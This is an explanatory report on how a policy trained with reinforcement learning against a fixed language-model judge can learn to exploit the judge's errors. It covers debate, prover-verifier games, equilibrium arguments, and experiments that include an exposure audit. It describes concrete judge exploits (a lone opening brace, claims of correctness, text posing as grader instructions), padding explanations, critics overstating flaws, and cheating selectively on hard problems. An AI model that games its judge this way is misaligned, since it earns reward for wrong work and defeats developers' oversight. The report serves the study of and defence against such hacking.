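# How honest play erodes when a trained model outgrows a fixed judge, and what can be done about it

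## How a model is trained against a judge

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages of training a large language model. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded attempts become more likely. A short program can assign the reward for a sum with a known answer. No such program exists for a research summary or a legal argument, so developers use a judge, which may be a person but is often another language model. The model in training, called the policy, learns to produce whatever the judge approves. If the judge approves only correct work, the policy learns to do the work correctly. But the policy gets more capable during training and the judge usually does not, so the policy may begin to find mistakes in the judge's scoring that it could not find at the start.

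### One step of training

A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper variant of an older method. In each step the policy receives a batch of problems and writes several different answers to each one. The judge scores every answer. The algorithm then compares each score r with the other scores for the same problem:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

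Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the judge accepts two, which get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If the judge had accepted only one answer, that answer's advantage would have been +2.6. If it had accepted seven, each of them would have got less than +0.4. If all eight answers get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

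This calculation doesn't use ground truth, meaning whether an answer is correct. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces it as strongly as a right one, and the reinforcement is strongest on hard problems, where the judge rarely accepts an answer.

Developers can avoid the risk when a rule can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek-AI on training a model to reason, describes a training stage of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Nearly all the questions were problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program could supply the reward. The team kept learned judges out of this stage because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs.

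### Three settings in which a judge supplies the reward

In the simplest setting, the policy works alone and a model grades it, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies this to an agent that writes research reports. A judge model gives each report 0 to 4 points on every criterion of a rubric, and the weighted average of those points forms the largest part of the reward. Other judges return only a yes or no. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) has a judge read each mathematical solution eight times and uses the share of favourable verdicts as the reward, so six approvals out of eight earn 0.75. Repeated reading evens out random variation in the judge's verdicts but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

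Debate adds a second player. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Both players see a question and choose their own answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One player's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration relevant to the choice, but can weigh the one the debate has reached.

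The same narrowing works on problems much too large to check directly. For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues used arguments like this to derive a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge that can only run quick checks (in polynomial time) and looks at single answers can settle questions in the class NP, where a quick check can confirm a proposed solution. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in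 board games of limited length.

That result assumes optimal play, and OpenAI's public summary of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), concedes that training is not guaranteed to reach it. The proposal also depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which only experiments can settle.

More recent debate experiments often give the two debaters different roles. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, Alice writes a solution and Bob, the critic, argues that it is wrong. If the judge's votes earn Alice a reward of r, Bob gets 1 − r. A single policy plays both roles under different instructions.

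The third setting is the prover-verifier game, where the judge is called the verifier. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set a trusted but limited verifier against a more powerful prover. The verifier is rewarded for reaching the right answer, and the prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is right. They wanted the game to end with completeness and soundness, two properties borrowed from the theory of proofs. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false one.

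Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models and school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They instructed one model to act sometimes as a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and sometimes as a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it. These rewards require knowing which solutions are correct, and Kirchner and colleagues had labels for this. Kenton and colleagues, in their AI-feedback and debate training, used ground truth only to measure the results.

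### Why the judge is usually fixed, and often weaker

A fixed judge is one that nobody updates while the policy trains against it. Even Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a new verifier every round, held it fixed while the prover was learning. One reason to keep a judge fixed, given in *DeepSeek-R1*, is that retraining a learned judge takes computing power and complicates the whole training process. A more basic obstacle is that correcting a judge requires knowing which of its verdicts were wrong, and judges are mostly used where nobody has recorded the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues point out that if such labels existed, developers would use them as the reward. Updating the judge also calls into question whether developers' earlier tests still apply to it and whether a reward of 0.8 late in training reflects the same standard as a reward of 0.8 early on.

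The judge tends to be weaker than the policy, partly because it has to read everything the policy writes, often several times, and small models do that faster and more cheaply. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short and suggested training models to predict human verdicts. They thought these models could be less capable than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Kenton and colleagues give a reason that doesn't depend on money, which is that a developer training its most capable model yet would naturally use a model from the previous generation as the judge.

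Researchers call the difference in ability between policy and judge the capability gap, and a reported gap means little without the method used to measure it. Kenton and colleagues had the judge attempt the problems itself, and it solved 66.7% of the validation set. The policy started slightly below that level and passed it after a little training. The judge can also be stronger than the policy, as in *Autorubric* (2026), where a commercial Gemini model grades a policy of only four billion parameters.

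### When honesty is an equilibrium

Whether training against a judge produces honest answers depends on the reward that honest answers receive. Anil and colleagues define a Nash equilibrium, a term from game theory, as a state in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. An honest equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players give the answers and reasons they have the best grounds to think correct and don't try to mislead the judge.

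In this example, Alice and Bob debate, each either arguing honestly or lying, and the judge catches every lie. Each cell below gives Alice's chance of winning and then Bob's. The numbers are invented.

| | Bob is honest | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| **Alice lies** | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If Alice and Bob are both honest, each wins half the time. Either would fall from 0.5 to 0 by switching to a lie, so the top-left cell is an equilibrium. It is the only one in the table, since a player facing a liar also does better by being honest. Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would work this way, with both players trying to tell the truth in every equilibrium. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves a related result for certain formal debates: the player arguing for the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff.

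If Alice finds one lie that the judge usually believes, that lie wins 70% of the time against an honest Bob, and the other three cells stay the same.

| | Bob is honest | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| **Alice lies** | **0.7, 0.3** | 0.5, 0.5 |

With this one cell changed, Alice can raise her payoff from 0.5 to 0.7 by lying, so mutual honesty is no longer an equilibrium. No other cell is an equilibrium either. If Alice lies, Bob does better by lying too (0.5 against 0.3). If Bob lies, Alice does better by returning to honesty, and then so does Bob. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which Alice lies with probability 5/7 and Bob with probability 2/7.

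Honesty could hold even with an imperfect judge, though. Honest play already earned Alice 50%, so a lie that worked 40% of the time would not have upset the honest equilibrium. A solver working alone has no opponent to share the reward with, so the comparison is between what honest answers earn from the judge and what any other answers earn.

Anil and colleagues found that the order in which the players choose their strategies also matters. Their best theoretical results came from games where the verifier commits first, choosing a strategy that accounts for the prover's best reply. They proved that these games are at equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. A fixed judge also commits first, but its makers generally chose it for how it handled existing answers, without accounting for the best reply a model could find.

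### False positives, false negatives and old answers

Alice's successful lie is a false positive, a wrong answer that the judge accepts. A false negative is a right answer that the judge rejects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the standard rates for both. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. A sound verifier has a false positive rate of zero against every prover.

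False negatives, which withhold reward from good work, and false positives, which reward bad work, both do harm. False positives are more closely connected to judge hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being correct. The policy can learn to exploit them from repeated rewards alone, without seeing how the judge works. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, makes a similar distinction between random errors, which mostly slow learning, and errors that the policy can learn to trigger, which lead to plateaus or collapse.

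Both rates depend on the set of answers as well as the judge, which is easy to forget when a judge's accuracy is reported as a single figure. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. It accepts 54 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%. Of the 40 wrong answers, 39 are ordinary mistakes, of which it accepts 3, and one has an odd form that it always accepts. Training rewards the odd form. Later, the policy again produces 40 wrong answers in 100, but 30 of them now have the odd form. The unchanged judge accepts all 30 and perhaps one of the other 10, so its false positive rate rises to about 78% and its accuracy falls to 63%.

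Irving and colleagues ran into a small version of this in 2018. Their judge was an image classifier, trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels and then held fixed. On random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors followed no obvious pattern. When an honest player and a lying player each declared a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%, which was evidence in favour of debate. But the lies that still succeeded clustered on claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

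Language-model judges can fail in odd ways. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, examined a judge that had a measured accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's ordinary answers but accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as the correct answer to 63% of mathematics problems.

A judge may make more mistakes on a stronger policy even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, presumably because the stronger models' mistakes look more like good work. That comparison is between different models, and according to the synthesis, nobody has directly measured how much such fixed tests understate the false positives a policy finds during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based mathematics checkers wrongly reject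 more answers as policies get stronger, and that model judges score better on fixed tests but are easier to hack.

### The example run

The rest of this report uses one hypothetical training run to compare the resources each remedy needs. A single solver trains against a fixed judge for 1,000 steps. At each step, the solver writes 8 answers to each of 64 problems, which makes 512 answers a step and 512,000 in all. The judge reads every answer 8 times, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, for a total of 4,096,000 readings.

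The example run is between two real cases in size. The runs of Lyu and colleagues had 300 steps of 32 problems with 8 answers each, or 76,800 answers, and the run in *DeepSeek-R1* had about 5.3 million. *Autorubric* gives a rough basis for estimating the cost of judging. Scoring 50 steps of 32 prompts with 8 answers each cost about $12 there, a little under a tenth of a cent per answer. At that rate, the judge's readings in the example run would cost about $3,800, though longer answers or a judge that reasons at length before its verdict could multiply that several times.

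## Why honest play can stop paying as the policy improves

The example run keeps the same judge for 1,000 steps while the solver gets better at its task. A short argument suggests that honest answers may not remain the best-paid ones for all of that time. It has five premises:

1. The judge makes systematic errors, meaning that there are particular kinds of wrong answer it usually accepts.
2. At least one of those kinds earns more reward than honest play.
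3. A weak policy almost never writes an answer of that kind.
4. Training raises the policy's ability, and such answers become more likely as a result.
5. When one appears and the judge accepts it, training reinforces it.

If all five are true, honest play eventually stops being the best strategy the policy can find, even though the judge has not changed.

An early paper on AI debate, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), modelled debate mathematically and warned of a problem outside the model: a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, as it might in the software running the debate. The paper didn't try to prove this. Kenton and colleagues have since proposed a much stronger hypothesis, that strong optimisation against any fixed provider of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless developers add something to prevent this.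 In every setup they tried, a single policy trained on a language model's verdicts learned to hack that judge, and the reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. But all their tasks were mathematics problems, so the claim that this holds for any provider of reward is still a conjecture.

The premises about ability are the least secure. Lyu and colleagues examined a judge that was fooled by a lone opening brace, which takes no skill to write. A weak policy rarely submits one because nothing has led it to, and training may make it more likely to do so just by shifting its habits. A proof with a well-hidden mistake fits the premises better, since a weak policy can't write one. Greater ability can also help honest play, because a stronger policy makes fewer ordinary mistakes.

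### Whether honesty was ever an equilibrium

The argument has two readings, which differ on whether mutual honesty was ever an equilibrium in the debate where Alice discovers a lie that beats an honest Bob 70% of the time. On the first reading, it was an equilibrium while Alice could tell only lies the judge would catch, and it stopped being one when she became able to tell a better lie. On the second, the better lie was always a legal move, so mutual honesty was never an equilibrium, and Alice was honest early on because training hadn't yet found her best reply.

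The second reading is literally correct for a language model, which gives every possible string some probability, however small. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) draws a matching distinction between a local equilibrium, where training has stopped finding improvements, and a global one, where no other policy would earn either player more. Honest play early in training may be only a local equilibrium. The limited-ability reading is still useful in practice because a run has a finite number of attempts, and an exploit that the policy won't produce in 512,000 answers can't affect that run.

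The two readings lead to different precautions. If the honest equilibrium depends on the policy's limited ability, a developer who sees honest play has learned something about how a policy of that strength behaves, and should check again whenever the policy improves. If the equilibrium never existed, honest play shows only that the policy hasn't found the flaw yet, so the developer has a reason to search for it before training, and to search harder than the policy will. The reward curve looks the same under both readings, so it can't show which one applies.

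### The same judge with a hundred times the exposure

Suppose the solver in the example run is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Honest play earns an average reward of

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Suppose there is also one exploit, a form of wrong answer that the judge accepts 95% of the time, so it earns 0.95 on average. Its effect on the run depends on its exposure, which is how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The table compares a weak policy with one that has learned to write the exploit more often, assuming each policy's rate stays constant throughout the run.

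| | Weak policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| How often the policy writes the exploit | 1 in 1,000,000 answers | 1 in 10,000 answers |
| How often the judge accepts it | 95% | 95% |
| Exposure, per million answers | 0.95 | 95 |
| Expected appearances in 512,000 answers | 0.5 | 51 |
| Expected appearances that earn reward | 0.5 | 49 |

The judge is the same in both columns. At the lower rate, about six runs in ten would finish without the exploit ever appearing. At the higher rate, it would appear about 51 times per run, and each time the judge accepts it, training makes the next appearance more likely.

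Monitoring the judge's overall error rate would give little warning of the exploit. Even when one answer in 10,000 uses the exploit, those answers make up only one in 4,000 wrong answers and raise the judge's false positive rate from 10% to 10.02%.

The averages also don't show that the exploit adds more reward on harder problems. On a problem the solver can reliably solve, a right answer earns 0.90, so the exploit adds 0.05. On a problem it can't solve, an honest attempt earns 0.10 and the exploit adds 0.85. A policy could therefore learn to work honestly on easy problems and cheat on hard ones, where people most need oversight.

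### Better honest work raises the honest payoff

However, training can improve honest answers too. If the solver comes to be right 80% of the time, honest play earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This increase from 0.58 makes some exploits earn less than honest play, such as one that the judge accepts 70% of the time.

But the judge's false negatives limit this improvement. Because the judge rejects a tenth of all right answers, even a solver that never makes a mistake earns only 0.90, less than the exploit's 0.95. If the judge accepted 97% of right answers, a solver that was right 99% of the time would earn 0.96 from honest work, and switching to the exploit would not raise its reward. So false negatives, which the previous section treated as the less dangerous error, contribute to hacking by lowering the reward for honest work.

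Honest work also has to become good enough before the exploit becomes common, and nothing in the training process guarantees that it will.

### An opponent can expose the exploit

Debate takes a different approach by letting Bob point out what Alice has done. If he exposes the exploit with probability q, and the judge always rejects an exposed exploit, Alice earns an average of 0.95 × (1 − q) from it. Honest play that earns 0.58 is the better strategy once q is above about 39%, and if honest play earns 0.74, the threshold falls to about 22%. Bob can therefore miss most exploits and honest play will still earn more.

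These thresholds hold only if Bob's criticism doesn't reduce the reward for honest answers. Kenton and colleagues found that it can. Their critic pointed to real mistakes, but it also wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained some catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary experiments with no limit on the length of its visible output, the critic hacked the judge and accuracy collapsed. If false criticism reduced the reward for honest answers in the example from 0.58 to 0.40, Bob would have to expose 58% of exploits instead of 39%, and experiments are needed to measure how many a trained critic does expose.

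Some of Bob's power comes from speaking second. He can adapt to Alice's solution, while she has to write one that will hold up against whatever he says. Kovařík and Carey proved that in their model, arguing last never hurts a player. They suggest measuring the advantage of arguing last as a warning sign, because if swapping the order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

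In their model, a dishonest player can also win without telling a direct lie. The judge will hear only a fixed number of arguments, each of which reveals one fact. The dishonest player reveals a fact that looks very damaging, and the honest player has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that explains it away. On some questions, it takes several such facts to answer one misleading argument. If the judge stops listening before the honest player has revealed them all, they will go with a surface impression. Kovařík and Carey proved that debate favours the truth if there are at least as many rounds as relevant facts, but with one round too few, the result can be as wrong as possible.

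Obfuscated arguments are even harder to deal with. Buhl and colleagues, who trace the problem to 2020 write-ups by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, define an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater can locate with a feasible amount of computation. Suppose Alice gives a proof of 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob can say that the proof contains an error, but he would have the same incentive to say so about a correct proof, so the judge asks him to name the step. If he guesses, he has a one in a thousand chance of being right, far below the 39% needed to make honesty worthwhile. Alice can use this strategy without knowing where the error is, because she only has to learn that proofs like this one win.

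Researchers have designed a protocol called prover-estimator debate to avoid this. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, so he no longer has to name the false one. The protocol's guarantee depends on stability, the assumption that small changes in those probabilities don't change the final result. Buhl and colleagues say this assumption may not hold for the questions developers care about.

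A good theoretical equilibrium is also no use if training can't reach it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models of one to eight billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about reading-comprehension questions. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. The larger models didn't improve steadily either. Guan and Hou write in their abstract that agents exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the players they measured barely learned anything, and they didn't measure obfuscation. Their experiment is better evidence that models are hard to train in this game than that honesty erodes in it.

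### Random errors give the policy nothing to aim at

The remaining reply is that the judge's errors may be random. If the judge accepted wrong answers purely at random, every kind of wrong answer would earn 0.10 and none would be worth repeating. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so their safety case addresses only systematic ones. The eight readings of each answer in the example run help for the same reason.

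The reply is sound for errors that really are random, but developers can easily mistake systematic errors for random ones, as the image judge in Irving and colleagues' debates showed. A judge run with its sampling randomness switched off also gives the same verdict on the same text every time, so its mistakes can be repeated even if they look random across a large collection of answers. The policy can repeat any answer that the judge wrongly rewarded and collect the reward again.

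Noise that no policy can exploit may still do damage, and one recent experiment measured how much.

### Training against deliberately weakened verifiers

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) wanted a task where they could calculate the true quality of every answer, so in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* they used the access rules that decide whether a software agent may take an action. Each decision depends on up to ten features of the situation, such as which tool the agent is using and what role the user has. There are 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out which features mattered to each decision.

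The policy, a four-billion-parameter model, had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible. The true score combined precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of a complete reason that the explanation covered. Arunkumar and colleagues built seven faulty verifiers and trained the policy against each for 150 steps. An exact verifier scored the same answers without affecting training. The policy started with a true score of 0.731 on rules it hadn't seen in training. Where the table has two scores, they come from two runs.

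| Verifier that supplied the reward | Its fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
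| Coarse categories | Can't tell similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | One rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Slightly strict overall | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to fix the decision. An explanation that cites everything always passes. If three features matter and the policy cites eight, the true score is about 0.55, but the verifier gives full marks. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of citations rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. At the end of the first run, the verifier's score on held-out rules was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. The policy padded its explanations even though the runs with an exact verifier show that honest improvement was possible from the same starting point.

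Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that policies exploit leniency towards behaviour they are able to produce. Their results with faulty verifiers fit this well, since only the two that failed to penalise padding led to padding. The outcome-only verifier was lenient too, but it soon gave every answer full marks, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of its 150 steps. Random noise didn't lead to an exploit, which supports the reply about random errors, but at 15% it left the policy worse than when it started. The language-model judge did no measurable harm. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis that any fixed judge will fail, because it comes from one run of 150 steps, which may not count as strong optimisation.

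Lenient errors also did more damage than strict ones. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and adjusted for the number of steps from which the policy learned anything. For the same amount of misranking, overly lenient verifiers lowered the true score 2.3 times as much as overly strict ones. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but the margin of error was too wide to confirm that figure.

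The padding recurred in all ten further runs with the sufficiency verifier. The loss relative to exact training was smaller, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with about 0.218 originally, and nobody has explained why.

Two of those configurations are relevant to the premise that a policy becomes able to exploit errors as it improves. Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 to the sufficiency verifier when its starting score was 0.672, but a better-prepared version that started at 0.764 lost 0.087. For the other model, Qwen3-4B, a stronger start didn't increase the loss. Ability may therefore act as a threshold, where a policy needs enough of it to exploit an error but gains little from having more. One pair of results is thin support for that. The policy was also citing unnecessary features before training, so these experiments show a verifier reinforcing an existing habit rather than a policy discovering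 a new exploit.

### Whether training creates hacks or inherits them

Some researchers think that existing habits are most of the story, and that reinforcement learning passes on hacks already present in the starting model. The theoretical case depends on a common addition to the reward, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is a policy that gives answer y to problem x with probability

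π*(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) × exp(r / β)

where r is the reward. If a right answer and an exploit both earn 1, training multiplies their probabilities by the same amount. Both become more common at the expense of rejected answers, but the ratio between them stays the same. Training acts as a filter, and honest play loses no ground to the exploit.

This is exact only when the rewards are equal. In the worked example, a right answer earns 0.90 on average and the exploit earns 0.95. If β is 0.01, the formula multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the right answer by e⁵, or about 150. The theory also describes an ideal end point, but real training runs for a limited number of steps, uses one set of parameters for every problem, and often has little or no penalty.

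In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied what those shared parameters do. They used 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a model of only about 100,000 parameters so that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer at every step. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong number. In some runs each problem had its own wrong number, and in others many or all problems shared one. The verifier's false positive rate was the same in every run.

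Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers was on wrong ones. When each problem had its own wrong number, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong number, the share averaged 16.0% after training, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs, and accuracy was 84.0%. The difference was much larger with the group-based algorithm described earlier, where training cut the share by 10 percentage points with separate wrong numbers and raised it by 66 with a shared one.

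Suppose the verifier accepts 11 as the answer to 3 × 4 but to none of the other 63 problems. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so each time the verifier rejects 11 on another problem, 11 also becomes less likely for 3 × 4. If the verifier instead accepts 11 on every problem, training on any of them makes 11 more likely for 3 × 4. Li and colleagues confirmed that this effect comes from the shared parameters. When they gave each problem its own copy of the model, it no longer mattered how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

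In a simplified version of Li and colleagues' mathematics, training favours a wrong answer when the share of problems that accept it is higher than the policy's overall pass rate. The worked example makes a similar comparison. The brace worked on 63% of problems, so it earned 0.63 on average. Training would favour it while honest play earned 0.58 and suppress it once honest play earned 0.74. Li and colleagues likewise note that a wrong answer can gain early in training and lose later, which supports the reply about better honest work. They warn that the formula leaves out other effects of similar size, and in their experiments the direction of change also depended on the size of the training steps.

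They suggest this could explain why earlier studies disagree. In work by Zhang, the wrong programs that a trained model wrote seemed to be ones the starting model already wrote, and they exploited gaps in the tests for particular tasks. In work by Khalifa and colleagues, training did amplify hacking, and the model's exploit was to edit the test file, which works on every task. Nobody has measured the relevant quantities in either case.

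The reinforcement premise therefore needs a qualification, because accepting an exploit on one problem isn't enough to reinforce it if the judge rejects it on most others. Language-model judges are still vulnerable, since the known exploits against them include short generic strings that work on many problems. A count of a judge's errors doesn't show whether they are shared across problems or scattered. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of errors from a verifier. Fixing the error shared by all problems left the policy 8 percentage points more accurate than fixing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate when training steps were larger.

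Neither experiment tests whether a policy will discover an exploit that it almost never produced before. Li and colleagues planted their exploit by including the wrong numbers in 3% of the model's initial training data.

### What the argument threatens in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sketch one for an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debate and continue training it while it is in use. The case depends on four claims: training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, the agent makes few mistakes at that equilibrium, further training keeps the error rate low during use, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.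 In a forum version of the sketch, UK AISI also lists reliable human input as a requirement for debate.

The argument weakens the equilibrium claim first. As evidence that training has settled, Buhl and colleagues propose checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look reasonable. The example run could pass both checks while the exploit's probability was still one in a million. They know that settling isn't enough, so they also ask for "exploration guarantees", evidence that the agent isn't missing high-reward strategies. Nobody yet knows how to provide these. One proposal is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward the best of them earns, but if that model wrote the exploit as rarely as the weak policy does, it would take about a million samples to find it once.

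Finding every high-reward strategy would then undermine the claim that the agent makes few mistakes. A solver that played its best reply to the example judge would submit the exploit every time, so all its answers would be wrong, even though the judge originally accepted only 10% of wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is bad.

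Their plan then depends entirely on the human input, which comes from a model that simulates human judges. The plan needs limits on people's systematic errors and on how much the simulation differs from people. They suggest testing human judges in trial debates where the truth is known, but they don't know how low the error must be. An average over trial debates could also mislead, because strong debaters will steer towards the arguments that judges handle worst.

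Continued training keeps the agent close to whatever the judge rewards. This protects against drift away from honest behaviour if honesty earns the most reward, but not if the judge has an exploitable error. Continued training also gives the agent more chances to find such an error. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers would appear about ten times in ten million further answers, even if training never reinforced it.

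The claim that the setting can tolerate errors is also open to doubt. Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could commit, at its error rate, before developers reset it. They note the objection that continued training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do the same harm. An exploit would raise the error rate at the same time.

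## Testing before training whether the judge will hold

The judge and the starting policy exist before training, so a developer can measure each exploit's exposure in advance. Lyu and colleagues built an audit on this idea and compared its predictions with the outcomes of 46 training runs.

### How to carry out an exposure audit

1. List the kinds of exploit that might fool the judge. Lyu and colleagues used 14 kinds that earlier research had found to work on language-model judges, including answers made only of symbols, random characters, bare claims to be correct, and text posing as an instruction to the grader.
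2. Measure how often the judge accepts each kind. They chose a typical text for each one and submitted it as the answer to 471 mathematics problems, giving the judge the same prompt and settings it would have in training.
3. Sample the starting policy to see how often it writes each kind. They collected 16 answers to each of 250 problems, 4,000 in all, and counted the exploits with automatic detectors.
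4. Multiply the two rates, then multiply by the number of answers in a training step. The result is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of the run.
5. Rank the kinds by that number.

The second step needs a specific text because a judge may accept one exploit far more often than another of the same kind. The acceptance rate for a single text differed from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points.

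The table shows the calculation for two kinds of exploit in one of their runs, which had 256 answers per step.

| Kind of exploit | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Claim that the answer is correct, with an explanation but no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

A developer who tested only the judge would have worried more about the second kind. The policy started exploiting the first, at step 60.

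This audit would be cheap for the example run. Having the judge read each of the 14 texts eight times on each of 471 problems would take 52,752 readings and cost about $50, compared with $3,800 for judging the run itself. The 4,000 sampled answers are less than 1% of the number the solver writes in training. Someone also has to write the detectors, which is easy for a string of symbols but much harder for a subtly wrong proof.

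### How well exposure predicted the first exploit

The policy that Lyu and colleagues trained, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote an exploit, and only 19 of its 174,760 ordinary answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds. They therefore planted exploits by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with exploits. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these amounts across three versions of the starting policy. An exploit that the judge often accepted was thus common in one version and rare in another, which let them separate the effect of how often the judge accepted an exploit from the effect of how often the policy wrote it.

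Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs with seven judges. In 24 of them, they paired four judges with each of the three starting policies, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. Nine runs tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three control runs had no planted exploits. They counted an exploit as having taken hold when accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

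An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. The table compares four measures for predicting which exploit would take hold. The last column covers the 24 runs with the first four judges. It shows the chance that a measure scores an exploit that took hold higher than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Runs where it ranked the first exploit highest | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
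|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the exploit | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes it | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | can't rank exploits | 0.379 |

The rate at which a judge accepts an exploit is a good guide to whether that exploit is dangerous, but a poor guide to which exploit will appear first. Accuracy on ordinary answers was misleading here, because the more accurate judge was hacked more often. It had an accuracy of 0.979 but accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, and the policy hacked it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from had an accuracy of 0.933 but accepted the brace on only 13% of problems, and the policy hacked it in one run of three.

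The 12 successes are weaker evidence than they look because those runs began from only three starting policies. Six later runs were a stricter test. Lyu and colleagues planted two kinds of exploit in each, making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of the two rates alone favored different exploits. They recorded their predictions before training. Exposure picked the right exploit in all six runs, and each one took hold within the predicted range of steps.

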